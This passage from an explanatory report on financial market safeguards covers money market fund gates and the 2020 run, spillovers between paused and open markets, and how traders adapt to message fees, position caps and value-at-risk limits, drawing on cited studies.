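If the fund has no gate, these informed investors should wait. If the news is good, they have lost nothing, and those who can leave their money in until the third date earn the extra cent. If it is bad, they can still withdraw a full dollar on the second date, because the fund will sell some loans to pay them. The uninformed investors who stay behind bear the loss.

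With a gate, if the news is bad, fifty people ask for a dollar each on the second date. Forty of them need the money, and the other ten are informed investors who just want to get out. The fund pays out its remaining $40 and then closes, so one in five has to wait until the third date and gets 95 cents. Suppose the delay costs another 3% to anyone who needed the money sooner. An informed investor who waited past the first date then loses about 1.3 cents on average if the news is bad and gains half a cent on average if it is good. If the chance of bad news is above about 28%, she does better to take her dollar on the first date, when the fund has plenty of cash.

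That is a preemptive run, and it can hurt the fund even if the news turns out to be good. The twenty informed investors take $20 on the first date, on top of the $20 the first group needs, which leaves $20 for thirty uninformed investors who will want their money on the second date.

The fifty shareholders in the earlier example could run without any news, just because they expected each other to. In Cipriani and colleagues' model, which leaves out that kind of panic, investors run only after some bad news, and the gate makes them act on it sooner.

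A fund could try to prevent the run by promising never to close, but investors would have reason to doubt the promise. In the example, once the bad news arrives, closing cuts the investors' combined loss from about $2.56 to $2.23, because the fund no longer sells loans for 90 cents. A fund that looks after its investors will therefore want to close, and the informed investors know this. The 2014 rule made the problem worse by preventing funds from giving up gates and fees by contract, as the Cato Institute, a free-market think tank, pointed out.

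The model gives the same result for a fee as for a gate. Even a small fee makes it worth leaving early if the odds are bad enough.

### March 2020

The rule allowing pauses was tested in the same weeks as the four American stock-market halts. In the two weeks from 9 March, institutions withdrew $96 billion from their prime funds, about 30% of the total.

*Liquidity Restrictions, Runs, and Central Bank Interventions* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2021) compared daily withdrawals from these funds in a calm month, 6 February to 6 March, with those in the two weeks of the run. The comparison used the latest percentage of weekly liquid assets that investors could have seen for each fund on each day, and adjusted for the fund's size, age, returns, costs and mix of assets.

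In the calm month, the share of assets a fund held in weekly liquid assets made no detectable difference to withdrawals. During the run, a fund with a share 6.5 percentage points lower (one standard deviation) lost an extra 0.9% of its money each day, about a third of the average daily outflow. The link was strongest near the threshold for pausing withdrawals. At funds below 40%, a difference of 6.5 points added about 2 percentage points to daily withdrawals, a third more than it did at funds above 50%.

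This last comparison rests on few funds. Cipriani and La Spada's sample had thirty institutional prime funds, and at the end of 2019 three quarters of them held 44% or less in weekly liquid assets. Withdrawals also responded to the percentage of weekly liquid assets at funds more than twenty points above the threshold, where a gate was unlikely. Some of the effect may therefore have come from investors simply preferring funds with more cash.

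The possibility of a gate changed investors' behavior, even though no fund closed its gate or charged a fee. Only one fund, Northern Institutional Prime Obligations, fell below the 30% threshold for weekly liquid assets. It continued to allow withdrawals, and investors kept taking money out. In July 2020 it announced that it would shut down.

Fund managers also changed their behaviour. Funds were supposed to spend their liquid assets in a crisis, but doing so brought them closer to the 30% threshold. The SEC concluded that managers kept these assets and sold longer-term loans instead, when hardly anyone was buying. Some parent companies bought assets from their own funds. Goldman Sachs bought $1.4 billion from one fund and $391 million from another, and Bank of New York Mellon bought almost $2.2 billion from one fund. The Cato Institute, citing Wall Street Journal reporting, says they did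 so to keep the funds above 30%.

The Federal Reserve announced on 18 March that it would lend to banks that bought assets from the funds. Lending began on 23 March, and within seven business days the funds had sold about $53 billion of assets this way. Withdrawals stopped, and the funds with the least in weekly liquid assets recovered most strongly. *Investor size, liquidity and prime money market fund stress*, an article from the Bank for International Settlements, reports that the funds hit hardest then rebuilt their cash most aggressively.

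### Weak funds or fear of the gate?

Investors may simply have left the weakest funds first. A fund with more weekly liquid assets can pay investors more easily, so a nervous investor would prefer it even if funds could not pause withdrawals.

Li and colleagues tried to separate the two motives with a second published figure, the share of a fund's money that it can turn into cash within a day, which did not affect whether the fund could pause withdrawals. Investors who worried only about getting paid the next day should have watched this figure most closely, but it had no significant effect on withdrawals. Controlling for the daily figure did not weaken the effect of the weekly one.

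Li and colleagues' other main test compared 2020 with the run of 2008, when prime funds had no gates. Institutions withdrew about 30% in both runs, over about the same time. In 2020, a fund's daily withdrawals were 0.14 percentage points higher for each percentage point less it held in weekly liquid assets. In 2008 the figure was 0.02, and the link was no stronger at funds with less cash. But investors may have ignored the percentage held in weekly liquid assets in 2008 because funds did not publish it. Li and colleagues had to estimate it from weekly records.

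Dollar funds based in Europe provide a cleaner comparison. European rules let one type of prime fund pause withdrawals when its liquid assets run low, but not the other. Cipriani and La Spada report that both types draw on the same institutional investors. In March 2020, daily outflows were 1.3 percentage points smaller at the funds that could not pause withdrawals, although the rules let those funds hold less in liquid assets. If investors had cared only about liquid assets, they should have favoured the funds that could pause.

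The two types of fund also price their shares differently. A fund with gates can keep a fixed price while the value of its loans slips a little, so the first investors out may get slightly more than their shares are worth. This gives investors another reason to leave early, which may explain part of the 1.3 points.

For American funds, Cipriani and La Spada used each fund's average percentage of liquid assets in late 2019, because withdrawals use up liquid assets and a low percentage in mid-March could be a result of the run. Funds with a percentage ten points lower in late 2019 had daily withdrawals 1.1 percentage points higher during the run. They put the total extra withdrawals at 20 points, but over the fifteen business days from 6 to 26 March the sum is nearer 16. Without the two funds that had by far the most cash, the estimate falls from 1.1 to 0.8 and becomes statistically weaker.

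Neither team found that risky loans explained the pattern. The floating share price didn't explain it either, since no institutional prime fund's price fell below $0.998. Cipriani and La Spada found larger withdrawals at fund companies that offered plenty of government funds alongside their prime ones, which suggests that investors also run more readily when they can easily move their money elsewhere. Cipriani was testing a prediction he had helped to make in 2014.

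The 30% threshold set off a preemptive run only among investors who were watching it. Prime funds for individual investors had the same rule and lost about 11% of their assets to withdrawals, but the funds closer to the threshold did not lose more. Individuals tended to leave when institutions were leaving other funds run by the same company. Data on visits to fund websites show that institutions did most of the monitoring.

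The rule allowing gates very probably made the 2020 run worse at the funds closest to the threshold for pausing withdrawals. It is harder to say how much smaller the run would have been without the rule. The 2008 run was just as large without it, but that run began when a fund lost money on bad debts, and no fund had such a loss in 2020.

### What the SEC changed

The SEC voted in July 2023 to remove the gates, again by 3 to 2, according to the law firm Dechert's *SEC Adopts Money Market Fund Reforms; Form PF Amendments* (2023).

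| | Rules from 2016 | Rules adopted in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Closing withdrawals | Up to 10 business days in any 90, if weekly liquid assets fall below 30% | Only when the fund is shutting down for good |
| Fees | Up to 2% below the 30% line; 1% by default below 10% | Required at institutional prime and tax-exempt funds when a day's net withdrawals exceed 5% of the fund; otherwise at the board's discretion |
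| Minimum daily liquid assets | 10% | 25% |
| Minimum weekly liquid assets | 30% | 50% |

The SEC gave two main reasons. The possibility of a gate had given investors a motive to leave early, and the 30% line had discouraged managers from using their cash. Many fund companies agreed, and J.P. Morgan's fund business reported that its clients saw 30% as a "bright line". These companies had an interest in blaming the rule, since several also argued that their funds had done little to cause the wider trouble in lending markets. But the SEC had proposed the rule itself, so defending it would have been easier.

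Some respondents wanted to keep gates and drop only the 30% line, leaving each board to decide when to close. The SEC refused because, without a line, investors would have to guess when a gate might come, and any sign of strain could lead them to withdraw their money. Gates worried investors more than fees because a fee takes a little of their money, while a gate can leave them unable to make next week's payroll.

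The new fee also has a trigger, withdrawals of more than 5% of a fund's assets in a day, though the SEC (2023) exempts a fund when raising the cash costs it almost nothing. The SEC argues that investors cannot easily see this trigger coming, because today's withdrawals depend on what many separate investors decide today, whereas yesterday's weekly liquid assets are a good guide to today's. The argument is weaker in a panic, when heavy withdrawals on one day often lead to more on the next. An investor who sees 4% leave on Monday may well rush to withdraw on Tuesday morning.

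The fee might also apply too rarely to matter much. The average institutional prime fund lost a little under 3% of its assets a day to withdrawals during the two-week run that Li and colleagues studied, so most funds would have charged nothing on a typical day.

Cipriani and La Spada, in an April 2024 revision, describe their results as consistent with the SEC's reasons for removing the gates, but their evidence comes from the 2020 run. A fair test of the new rules needs another scare in which institutions rush for cash. In 2020, investors pulled money much faster from funds with less in weekly liquid assets than from other funds. If fear of the gates caused that gap, it should be smaller in the next scare. If it isn't, investors were mostly avoiding weak funds all along.

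## Where does trading go when one market pauses?

In March 2020, investors left prime funds more readily when the same company also offered a government fund. People who trade shares usually have alternatives too. If an exchange pauses trading in a share, they may trade it on another exchange or sell something whose price follows it, such as a futures contract. They may also sell a different holding in place of the one they cannot sell. Economists call these effects spillovers.

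Subrahmanyam's 1994 paper includes a case where a circuit breaker stops both a main market and a smaller "satellite" market. Traders move from the main market to the satellite, and as they do, liquidity and price swings shrink on the main market and grow on the satellite.

A trader who fears a halt may move some sales to another market, even one that will stop at the same moment. In the earlier example, a pension fund has six blocks of shares to sell, each of which takes 0.1% off the price on the main exchange. Suppose a smaller exchange also trades the share, but each block sold there takes off 0.4%. If the fund can split its sale between morning and afternoon, the price never falls by more than 0.3%, so the fund has no reason to use the smaller exchange. If it fears a halt and sells everything in the morning, the sixth block would sell for 0.6% less on the main exchange but only 0.4% less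 on the smaller one, so the fund sends that block there.

Stopping both markets together does not prevent this, because the fund moves its sale before the halt, and a joint halt can only stop people from moving after it begins. Guillaumie and colleagues cite a 1990 study by Morris and others, which concluded that uncoordinated halts are more likely to harm a market than improve it, because volatility and the demand for quick trades both rise in the markets that stay open.

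### The same share on another exchange

In Europe, many shares trade on several venues, and one venue can interrupt trading in a share while the others carry on. Guillaumie and colleagues followed orders in 2016, comparing each share's main exchange with the smaller venues that also traded it, during the interruption and for equally long periods before and after.

| Venue that paused | Venue that stayed open | Trading on the open venue during the pause |
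|---|---|---|
| Main exchange | Smaller venue | Volatility fell by 70%; the spread widened from 0.4% to 1.1% of the price |
| Smaller venue | Main exchange | New orders rose by 28%; the spread hardly changed |
| Smaller venue | Another smaller venue | The spread widened |

Orders moved to the main exchange when a smaller venue paused. When the main exchange paused, however, orders did not move to the smaller venues, and traders there cancelled more orders than they placed. Guillaumie and colleagues call this a "hidden" circuit breaker because trading almost stops on venues that are officially open.

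A market maker on a small venue sets his prices largely by watching the main exchange. When that exchange pauses, he widens his spread to protect himself from better-informed traders. On a share worth €20, the spread goes from 8 cents to 22. Most of these pauses last about four minutes, so few sellers would accept the worse price rather than wait.

Guillaumie and colleagues also cite a 2012 study by Gomber and others, which found that trading on the satellite market deteriorated during a halt on the home market and recovered only when the home market reopened. Allen and Bercich (2017) saw the same pattern in Britain, where spreads widened and the quantity on offer fell on every venue just before and during a halt on the London exchange.

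Trading on other venues can provide information about a share's value during a halt. Between 2002 and 2005, traders could use other American venues to trade shares whose opening the New York Stock Exchange had delayed. Chakrabarty and colleagues found that these trades revealed a significant amount about the shares' value, beyond what the exchange's own indicative prices showed. When a venue has plenty of its own buyers and sellers, they can set a price without the main market.

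The European results also come from fairly calm periods. Guillaumie and colleagues left out interruptions that came within ten minutes of each other, because they needed normal trading before and after each one. On 24 June 2016, the day after Britain voted to leave the European Union, 658 of the 1,250 interruptions in shares came in such clusters. Traders who expect interruptions all afternoon may be less willing to wait.

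An open second market can also calm the first, which is how Berkman and Steenbeek explained the lack of a magnet effect in Japanese share-index futures. Regulators therefore face a trade-off, because a second market gives traders less reason to rush toward a limit but also lets them keep trading after the limit has stopped the first market.

### 6 May 2010

On the day of the Flash Crash, the New York Stock Exchange slowed trading in shares that moved too fast, while other American exchanges kept trading the same shares as usual. The first large increase in these slowdowns came at about 1 p.m., well before the crash, according to the official summary reproduced in Can Turtles Fly's *Flash Crash report released* (2010).

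American rules normally require an exchange to respect better prices on other exchanges. If one exchange responds too slowly, the others can declare "self-help" and ignore it. Nasdaq and BATS did this to NYSE Arca, the main listing exchange for almost all exchange-traded funds. These funds hold baskets of shares or other assets, and their own shares trade on an exchange like a company's. Misunderstood Finance's *CFTC/SEC Release Preliminary Findings on May 6 Unusual Market Events* (2010) quotes the regulators' early findings that losing access to Arca's orders may have hurt these funds more than other securities.

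For more than five minutes from 2:44 p.m., the New York exchange's quotes in 1,665 securities also arrived 5 to 20 seconds late or more, according to ForexLive (2010). Anyone using these quotes to trade on another exchange was working from old prices.

The final report by the SEC and the futures regulator discusses the slowdowns and the self-help declarations among additional factors that might have had an effect. Neither is enough to show that mismatched safeguards caused the crash, since the slowdowns were a response to fast-moving prices.

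The regulators were more positive about a pause in S&P 500 futures. The futures exchange, CME, briefly stops trading when waiting orders could cause too large a price move, and it did so for five seconds that afternoon. In a passage reproduced by Misunderstood Finance (2010), the regulators called such a pause an effective way to let people reassess and algorithms reset their parameters. Five seconds is too short for most people to reassess, so the benefit probably came mainly from the algorithms resetting.

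American regulators then coordinated pauses across stock exchanges. By June 2010, every American market paused trading in an S&P 500 share for five minutes if its price moved 10% within five minutes. Limit up-limit down, which replaced this rule, also covers every exchange and off-exchange venue.

Even a market-wide halt does not take effect at every venue at the same instant. Connault (2020), writing for the exchange operator IEX, gives an example from the first such halt of March 2020. NYSE Arca filled an order for 100 eBay shares more than 60 milliseconds after Nasdaq, eBay's home exchange, had stopped trading. A fast program can do a lot in that time, although this was one small trade.

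### When a linked asset keeps trading

A pause in one security can also disrupt securities whose prices depend on it. Moser (1990), in an article for the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, described this problem for investors who hedge with futures. An investor who owns shares may sell futures against them, so that a gain on one offsets a loss on the other. If one of the two markets stops, she may be unable to collect her gain while her loss continues to grow, leaving her unprotected.

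On Monday, 24 August 2015, shares fell in Asia and Europe before American markets opened. S&P 500 futures fell to their overnight floor, 5% below Friday's close. SPY, the most heavily traded exchange-traded fund, which tracks the S&P 500, dropped more than 5% before the opening, according to the SEC's *Equity Market Volatility on August 24, 2015* (2015). With futures stuck at their floor, traders lost their usual guide to where shares would open.

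InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide* reported that nearly half of the securities that the funds held did not start trading when the New York exchange opened, although the funds themselves were open. Limit up-limit down caused 1,278 pauses on August 24, and 1,058 of them were in 327 exchange-traded products, a group that includes these funds.

Normally, market makers keep a fund's price close to the value of its holdings by buying whichever is cheaper and selling the other. Suppose a fund holds equal amounts of two shares that both closed at 100 on Friday. One now trades at 94, and the other has not opened but could plausibly open between 88 and 98, so the fund is worth between 91 and 96. A cautious market maker may bid only 91, even though his best guess is 93.5, because he cannot yet sell the second share to offset his risk. Some funds did trade at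 sharp discounts to the value of their holdings that morning, as the head of the SEC said in Markets Media's *August Volatility Draws SEC Scrutiny on ETFs*.

Shares that had not yet opened cannot explain all of the price swings. A fund that tracks the Nasdaq 100 also swung wildly, although every Nasdaq-listed share opened on time. Eighty percent of exchange-traded products never paused.

Two economists at the SEC looked for what set the paused funds apart. Gerig and Murphy (2016), in *The Determinants of ETF Trading Pauses on August 24th, 2015*, counted 302 paused funds out of 1,569 and analysed 926 in detail. They divided the funds into four equal groups by each characteristic and compared the top group with the bottom:

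- Funds with the largest jumps in trading volume were 7 times more likely to pause.
- Funds whose waiting orders had shrunk the most were 5 times more likely to pause.
- Funds that most closely followed the S&P 500 were 21 times more likely to pause.

The last result held even after the economists allowed for volume and waiting orders. They suggest that investors who want to reduce their exposure to American shares quickly will sell the funds that follow the whole market. That fits with selling having moved from the stuck futures into funds. But investors would naturally sell these funds in any broad fall, so the study cannot show how much of the selling the futures floor caused. Neither a fund's size nor its usual daily trading volume predicted whether it paused.

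### The nights before the halts of March 2020

The same 5% floor stopped the futures from falling further on the nights before three of the four halts in March 2020. But traders could still sell the SPY fund, and on 9 March it was already down 7% at about 9:10 a.m., according to Connault.

The circuit breaker is based on the S&P 500 index, not SPY's price. The index counts each share at its previous close until the share first trades in the regular session. One second after the 9:30 opening, the index was down 3.6%, although SPY had opened down more than 7%. Two seconds later, only 200 of the index's 369 New York-listed companies had traded. Connault estimates that with up-to-date prices the index would have reached the trigger at 9:30:01, more than four minutes before it did.

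So anyone watching SPY could see that a halt was very likely, and had those four minutes to trade shares before it came. There is little evidence from these days on whether people hurried to do so.

An industry task force on the circuit breakers proposed two changes to bring the futures into line with shares, and CME adopted both in October 2020, as the MWCB Working Group reported:

- The overnight limit on S&P 500 futures and other main share-index futures widened from 5% to 7%, which matches the first market-wide trigger. A moving limit of 3.5% also applies overnight.
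- After a 7% or 13% halt, futures reopen after ten minutes, five minutes before shares can.

With the wider limit, traders can use futures prices to see how far the market has fallen, up to the 7% drop that triggers the first halt. Previously, they had to rely on SPY or guesswork for drops between 5% and 7%. The Working Group also considered lowering the first trigger for shares to 5% to match the old futures limit, but rejected this because the industry's earlier triggers had been too tight. The new limit may not always be wide enough. On 9 March, SPY was already down more than 7% twenty minutes before the opening, so futures would probably have hit the new limit too.

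CME's rule still stops both markets together for the first ten minutes, as the reformers of 1988 wanted, but then deliberately lets trading move to the futures for five minutes before the shares reopen. During that time, a shareholder who cannot sell her shares can sell futures instead, and everyone else can use the resulting price to estimate roughly where the shares should reopen. The rule gives up some protection in return for a better reopening price. A rush into futures could also carry the panic into the share auction, and only an actual halt will show whether this effect outweighs the benefit of the better price.

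BlackRock (2015), a large provider of exchange-traded funds, also argued after August 2015 for consistent rules across shares, funds, futures and options. It had an interest in the change because its funds had suffered from inconsistent rules, but the 2020 changes followed the same logic. Coordination was less common elsewhere. In a 2016 survey cited by Guillaumie and colleagues, six of fifteen exchanges that ran both share and derivatives markets coordinated halts between them, and all six were outside the European Union.

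The New York Stock Exchange tried instead to loosen the link between the stock and futures markets. Its Rule 80A restricted arbitrage between them when a trade would push a share's price further in the direction it had just moved. In *Circuit Breakers, Trading Collars, and Volatility Transmission Across Markets*, Goldstein (2015) reports that share prices swung slightly less during the day under the rule. The effect was weaker in falling markets, when people worry most about a crash.

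### Selling something else

A pause in one share can affect others that have no formal connection to it. Suppose a fund needs to raise €2 million today and planned to sell €1 million of shares in each of two companies. If the first company's shares stop trading, the fund has to sell €2 million of the second's, doubling the pressure on their price. A trader who has borrowed money may also have to sell other shares if her broker demands cash to cover her losses on the paused one.

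A pause in one share can also protect others. Many trading programs use price changes in one share to predict changes in others. If a share is moving wildly for reasons that don't affect other shares, a pause takes its prices out of those calculations.

Brugler, Linton and colleagues (2018) compared the two effects in *The cross-sectional spillovers of single stock circuit breakers*, a Bank of England working paper. They studied 600 shares on the London Stock Exchange in July and August 2011, when more than 169 trading halts occurred, each lasting at least five minutes. For the largest companies, a halt began if a trade would have been more than 5% from the last price, or more than 10% from the price set at the last auction.

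To estimate what other shares would have done without the halt, the researchers used "near-halts", times when a share came within 1% of its limit but did not reach it. They matched each halt with near-halts at a similar date and time of day, then compared how all the other shares in the market behaved in the two cases.

Many studies compare the paused share with shares that nearly paused, which gives misleading results. A share that nearly paused must have turned back or slowed down, so it will look calmer afterwards whether or not halts work. Brugler and colleagues demonstrated the problem by inventing a 7% limit. Shares that crossed it appeared to become much more volatile and to trade more heavily, although crossing it did not halt trading. Looking only at shares other than the paused one avoids most of this distortion.

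During a halt in one share, volatility in the others was about half a standard deviation lower than during a near-halt, and spreads were slightly narrower, by about 5% of a standard deviation. Brugler and colleagues found no significant change in trading volume, the number of trades or returns. If traders had been selling other shares instead of the paused one, volume should have risen and prices fallen.

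Bad news that affects many companies would tend to make the other shares more volatile during the halts, because a share that reaches its limit has usually had worse news than one that stops just short. Yet the other shares were calmer. However, the sample does not include a crisis as severe as some in other years, and people are most likely to sell whatever they can to raise cash when everything is falling.

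Cui and Gozluklu (2016), by contrast, found larger price moves and heavier trading in other shares when they studied 54 US pauses under the single-share rule introduced after the Flash Crash. They linked the pauses to strategies such as pairs trading, in which a trader buys one share and sells a similar one, hoping the gap between their prices will close. If one share stops trading, she cannot close both sides of the bet and may have to buy or sell something else to limit her risk.

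Brugler and colleagues suggest that the difference comes partly from the triggers. Abnormal trading in one company tended to trigger the American pauses, while London's limits also responded to more general volatility. There were only 54 American pauses, so a few unusual cases could also have strongly affected the results. In an older study of New York halts caused by company news, Jiang, McInish and Upson (2009) found that spreads in related shares widened during the halt, but more shares were on offer and more changed hands.

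Market-wide breakers can also make unrelated shares fall together. If a halt depends on an index, a large fall in bank shares brings the halt closer for everyone, including people who own only drug company shares. Those people may then sell, although nothing about the drug companies has changed. Liu and Zeng (2019) showed in a theoretical model that such contagion can arise in stressed markets, even between companies whose fortunes are unrelated. Their account fits what happened in China in January 2016, but two days of halts are too few to confirm it.

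### Trading outside the breaker's hours

America's market-wide circuit breakers apply only during the regular session, so SPY's fall before the opening on 9 March did not trigger a halt. Several American exchanges have sought to trade shares nearly round the clock on weekdays. Unless the breakers or other limits cover the extra hours, more trading will take place without them.

Crypto platforms trade around the clock, and some offer tokens that track the price of an ordinary share. A platform outside American exchange rules need not stop when the share's home exchange does. If the platform takes its prices from that exchange, the European evidence suggests that its spreads would widen during a halt and trading would be thin. If it attracts enough buyers and sellers to set its own price, as SPY did before the opening in March 2020, selling there could push the price past the level that triggered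 the halt. The token would have the most influence over a weekend, when the exchange is closed, leaving shareholders with no other price to go by on Monday morning.

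## How do people adapt to rate limits and exposure caps?

A trader who reaches a rate limit or an exposure cap can usually keep trading, though she may have to send fewer messages, pay for the extra ones or hold a smaller position. Because she isn't locked into her position, she has little reason to rush and more reason to rearrange her business to fit under the limit.

### A charge on unfilled orders

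Many exchanges limit messages through the order-to-trade ratio, the number of orders a firm sends divided by the number of trades it makes. A firm that sends 5,000 orders in a day and makes 50 trades has a ratio of 100:1. Firms that exceed a set ratio pay for each extra order.

Regulators worry that orders meant to be cancelled mislead others about how many people want to buy or sell. But honest market makers also place many orders for each trade. A market maker who quotes five buying prices and five selling prices for a share may replace all ten orders each time the market moves, and trade once an hour. If every replacement costs money, she can leave old prices in place and risk losing to someone with newer information, or she can offer fewer shares.

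The Milan exchange began charging firms that sent many orders for each trade they made on 2 April 2012, at the request of Consob, the Italian market regulator. Firms paid 1 cent for each order beyond 100 per trade, 2 cents beyond 500 and 2.5 cents beyond 1,000, up to €1,000 a day. A firm that sent 150,000 orders and made 1,000 trades in a day would have paid €500 for the last 50,000 orders. The exchange calculated the ratio of orders to trades daily, so a firm could not offset a high ratio one day with a low one the next.

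Few firms were over the line to begin with. Friederich and Payne (2015), in *Order-to-trade ratios and market liquidity*, cite Consob's own study, which found that seven of about 90 member firms averaged more than 100:1 in the four months before the charge. The highest average was 1,947:1. Once the charge began, the daily average for the whole market dropped from between 30:1 and 200:1 to 10:1 or less, and the exchange collected almost nothing. Firms of this kind could easily afford €1,000 a day, so Friederich and Payne suspect that they cut back to avoid provoking Consob into something harsher. (Italy brought in a tax on high-speed trading in 2013 anyway.)

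Friederich and Payne measured the effect on liquidity by comparing 51 Italian shares with 51 similar shares from five other eurozone countries, from two months before the change to two months after. Relative to the foreign shares, the quantity on offer in Milan fell by about 20% at the best prices and by about 30% across the five best price levels. The spread did not change, but each trade moved the price about 45% further than before.

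The pattern suggests that traders changed their orders to fit the rule. The orders that disappeared fastest were those well away from the best price, which seldom lead to a trade and so raise a firm's ratio. Firms could also have sent their orders to rival venues, which had no charge. Milan's share of trading slipped from about 82% to 79%, but the quantity on offer across all venues combined also fell, so the rivals did not make up the loss.

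Capelle-Blancard (2015), in *Curbing the Growth of Stock Trading?*, instead found that the charge had no meaningful effect on liquidity or volatility, comparing Italian shares mainly with German ones from 2011 to 2013. The two studies agree about the spread. Capelle-Blancard used daily prices, volumes and spreads but had no order-book data, so he could not have seen a fall in the quantity on offer.

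On 1 April 2012 the Canadian regulator IIROC, which bills the industry for the cost of watching the market, began charging for every message as well as every trade, with no threshold. Malinova, Park and Riordan (2013), in *Do retail traders suffer from high frequency traders?*, studied 248 large Canadian companies in March and April. They identified 94 trading accounts, fewer than 3% of the total, that sent 82% of all messages. These accounts sent 31% fewer messages in April than in March, and began cutting back a few days before the charge took effect.

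The charge came to about 0.022 cents a message, so an average account in this group, with 250,000 messages a day, would have paid about 55 dollars a day. Malinova and colleagues attribute the large response to uncertainty. IIROC divided each month's bill afterwards according to how many messages each party had sent, so nobody knew the price in advance. A firm that expected its rivals to cut back could expect to pay a larger share of the bill, which gave it a reason to cut back too, much as the fifty shareholders in the earlier example had a reason to sell once others did.

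Market-wide spreads rose by 9%. People with orders waiting in the book also lost more to better-informed traders, which is consistent with market makers updating their prices less often. The 2013 draft finds that small investors paid no more than before when they traded immediately. But another version of the study, *Do Retail Investors Suffer from High Frequency Traders?* (2012), puts the rise in spreads at 13% and finds that small investors paid 9% more. Neither figure is very secure, because the 2013 draft compares one month with the next and has no second market to show what would have happened without the charge. The evidence for a fall in messages is stronger. *High Frequency Market Making to Large Institutional Trades* (2019) also finds one, of about 20% among high-speed traders.

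### Orders that escape the charge

In June 2012, the American trading venue Direct Edge started charging firms that sent more than 100 messages per trade, but it dropped the charge after three months. Friederich and Payne report that Direct Edge had found the charge could discourage firms from quoting at several price levels in shares that seldom trade. An exchange can avoid this by exempting the orders it wants to keep.

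Oslo's stock exchange charged firms that sent more than seventy messages per trade. Jørgensen, Skjeltorp and Ødegaard (2014), in *Throttling hyperactive robots*, found that traders quickly adjusted to avoid the fee. In a 2017 draft, Jørgensen and colleagues report that message-to-trade ratios fell while spreads, volatility and the quantity on offer hardly changed. They credit the fee's design, which encouraged firms to supply liquidity.

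Jørgensen and colleagues found in their 2016 draft that the average order grew larger, which may explain how traders managed this. Suppose a trader has ten buy orders of 100 shares each waiting at the same price, and one fills. Her order-to-trade ratio is 10:1. If she instead places a single order for 1,000 shares and a seller fills 100 of them, her ratio is 1:1. In both cases she is still offering to buy 900 shares.

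India tried both approaches on stock futures. In *When is the Order to Trade fee effective?*, Aggarwal, Panchapagesan and Thomas compared futures on about 40 companies with the shares of similar companies that had no futures, for three months before and after each charge.

| | October 2009 | July 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| Who introduced it | The National Stock Exchange, to relieve its overloaded systems | SEBI, the market regulator, out of concern about trading programs |
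| Orders it covered | All | Only those from trading programs, and only if more than 1% from the last price; market makers exempt |
| Average orders per trade before | 26 | 69 |
| Change in orders per trade | Fell by 4 | No significant change |
| Spread | Narrowed by about 30% | Narrowed by about a quarter |
| Quantity on offer | Rose by about 14% | No significant change |

The 2012 exemption let traders avoid the charge by placing orders close to the last price. If that price was 500 rupees, a program could send and cancel unlimited orders between 495 and 505 without being charged. The proportion of futures orders outside the exempt range fell by 13 percentage points, but the overall ratio did not fall. Some of the shift in futures orders may have had another cause, since orders in the underlying shares, which were not subject to the charge, also moved closer to the last price, by about 9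 points.

The 2009 charge had no exempt range, but traders could still leave the futures market. Orders per trade rose by about a quarter in the underlying shares. Aggarwal and colleagues interpret this as message-heavy trading moving from futures to shares.

Aggarwal and colleagues argue that liquidity improved in 2009 because the charge removed orders that had been clogging the exchange and exposing market makers to more risk. They may be right, but they compared futures with shares, so anything else that improved the futures market that autumn would look like an effect of the charge. Spreads also narrowed in 2012, when the ratio did not fall, so something other than fewer messages can narrow them.

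SEBI has since loosened the rule for options. From April 2026, option orders are exempt from the charge if they are within 40% or 20 rupees of the last price, whichever is wider (Business Today, 2026). The old range was 0.75%. For an option that last traded at 10 rupees, the top of the exempt range rose from just above 10.07 rupees to 30.

### Moving the position

A trader who reaches an exposure cap on one exchange can build the rest of the position on another. The best-known case is Amaranth Advisors, a hedge fund that bet heavily on American natural gas in 2006. Levin (2007) told the Senate in *Excessive Speculation in Natural Gas Prices* that the fund held as many as 100,000 contracts for delivery in a single month. At times that summer it held about 40% of all the contracts for the coming winter on NYMEX, the main American exchange for energy futures.

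*Excessive Speculation in the Natural Gas Market* (2007) is a report by the staff of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, who drew on exchange records to reconstruct trading by the fund Amaranth. When NYMEX told Amaranth to reduce its position, the fund did so but also bought more on ICE, an electronic exchange that had no trading limits, according to a summary by the subcommittee. The ICE contracts paid out based on the NYMEX price, so Amaranth was making the same bet on a different exchange. The fund collapsed in September 2006 after losing about $6 billion.

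The report recommended that Congress close the "Enron loophole", the exemption that kept federal regulators from policing ICE as they did NYMEX. Congress did so in 2008 for contracts that play a large part in setting prices. The blog Knowledge Problem objected that the report has many charts of Amaranth's holdings but none of how much gas prices swung. This objection concerns whether the fund's size harmed the market. There is much stronger evidence, from the trading records, that the cap failed to shrink the fund's bet.

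Amaranth cut its NYMEX position as ordered, but the exchange's limit failed because it could neither see nor limit what Amaranth held elsewhere. The combined limits on shares and derivatives that the White House considered in 1988 were meant to address the same problem.

A bank can also shrink a position just for the day it is measured. Leverage rules cap a bank's assets relative to its own capital. Munyan (2015), in *Regulatory Arbitrage in Repo Market*, studied an American market in which dealers borrow cash overnight against securities. Some dealers were owned by foreign banks whose home regulators checked leverage on the last day of the quarter. These dealers cut their borrowing in the market by about $170 billion on average before each quarter ended, then borrowed again. American banks had to report an average over the quarter, so they gained little from a brief cut, and Munyan found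 no such dip among them.

### Limits on measured risk

Many banks and funds cap the risk of a position instead of its size. The usual measure is value-at-risk, the loss that a position should exceed on only a small proportion of days, often 1%. If the daily returns on €100 million of shares follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1%, then

value-at-risk = 2.33 × 1% × €100 million = €2.33 million

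because a normally distributed return falls more than 2.33 standard deviations below its average 1% of the time.

Value-at-risk ignores how bad the worst 1% of days are. For example, a trade that earns €100,000 on 199 days out of 200 and loses €15 million on the other has a value-at-risk of zero, because it loses money only 0.5% of the time. A trader can therefore add it without using up any of the limit.

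Basak and Shapiro (2001), in *Value-at-Risk-Based Risk Management*, worked out how an investor who just wants to do well should act under a value-at-risk limit. He insures against moderately bad outcomes, which count toward the limit, but not against the very worst, because they do not count and cost the most to insure. He may hold more risky assets than an investor with no limit, and he loses more when the worst happens.

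They propose limiting the expected size of losses as well as how often they occur. International bank rules have since moved in this direction, replacing value-at-risk with the average loss on the worst days. For the example trade, the average loss over the worst 1% of days is about €7.5 million.

Basak and Shapiro's result is theoretical, but at least one bank responded to its limit by changing how it measured risk. The same Senate subcommittee reported in 2013 that JPMorgan's investment office exceeded its value-at-risk limit in January 2012. The bank then adopted a new model that cut the office's measured value-at-risk by about half, and the office kept building positions that lost more than $6 billion.

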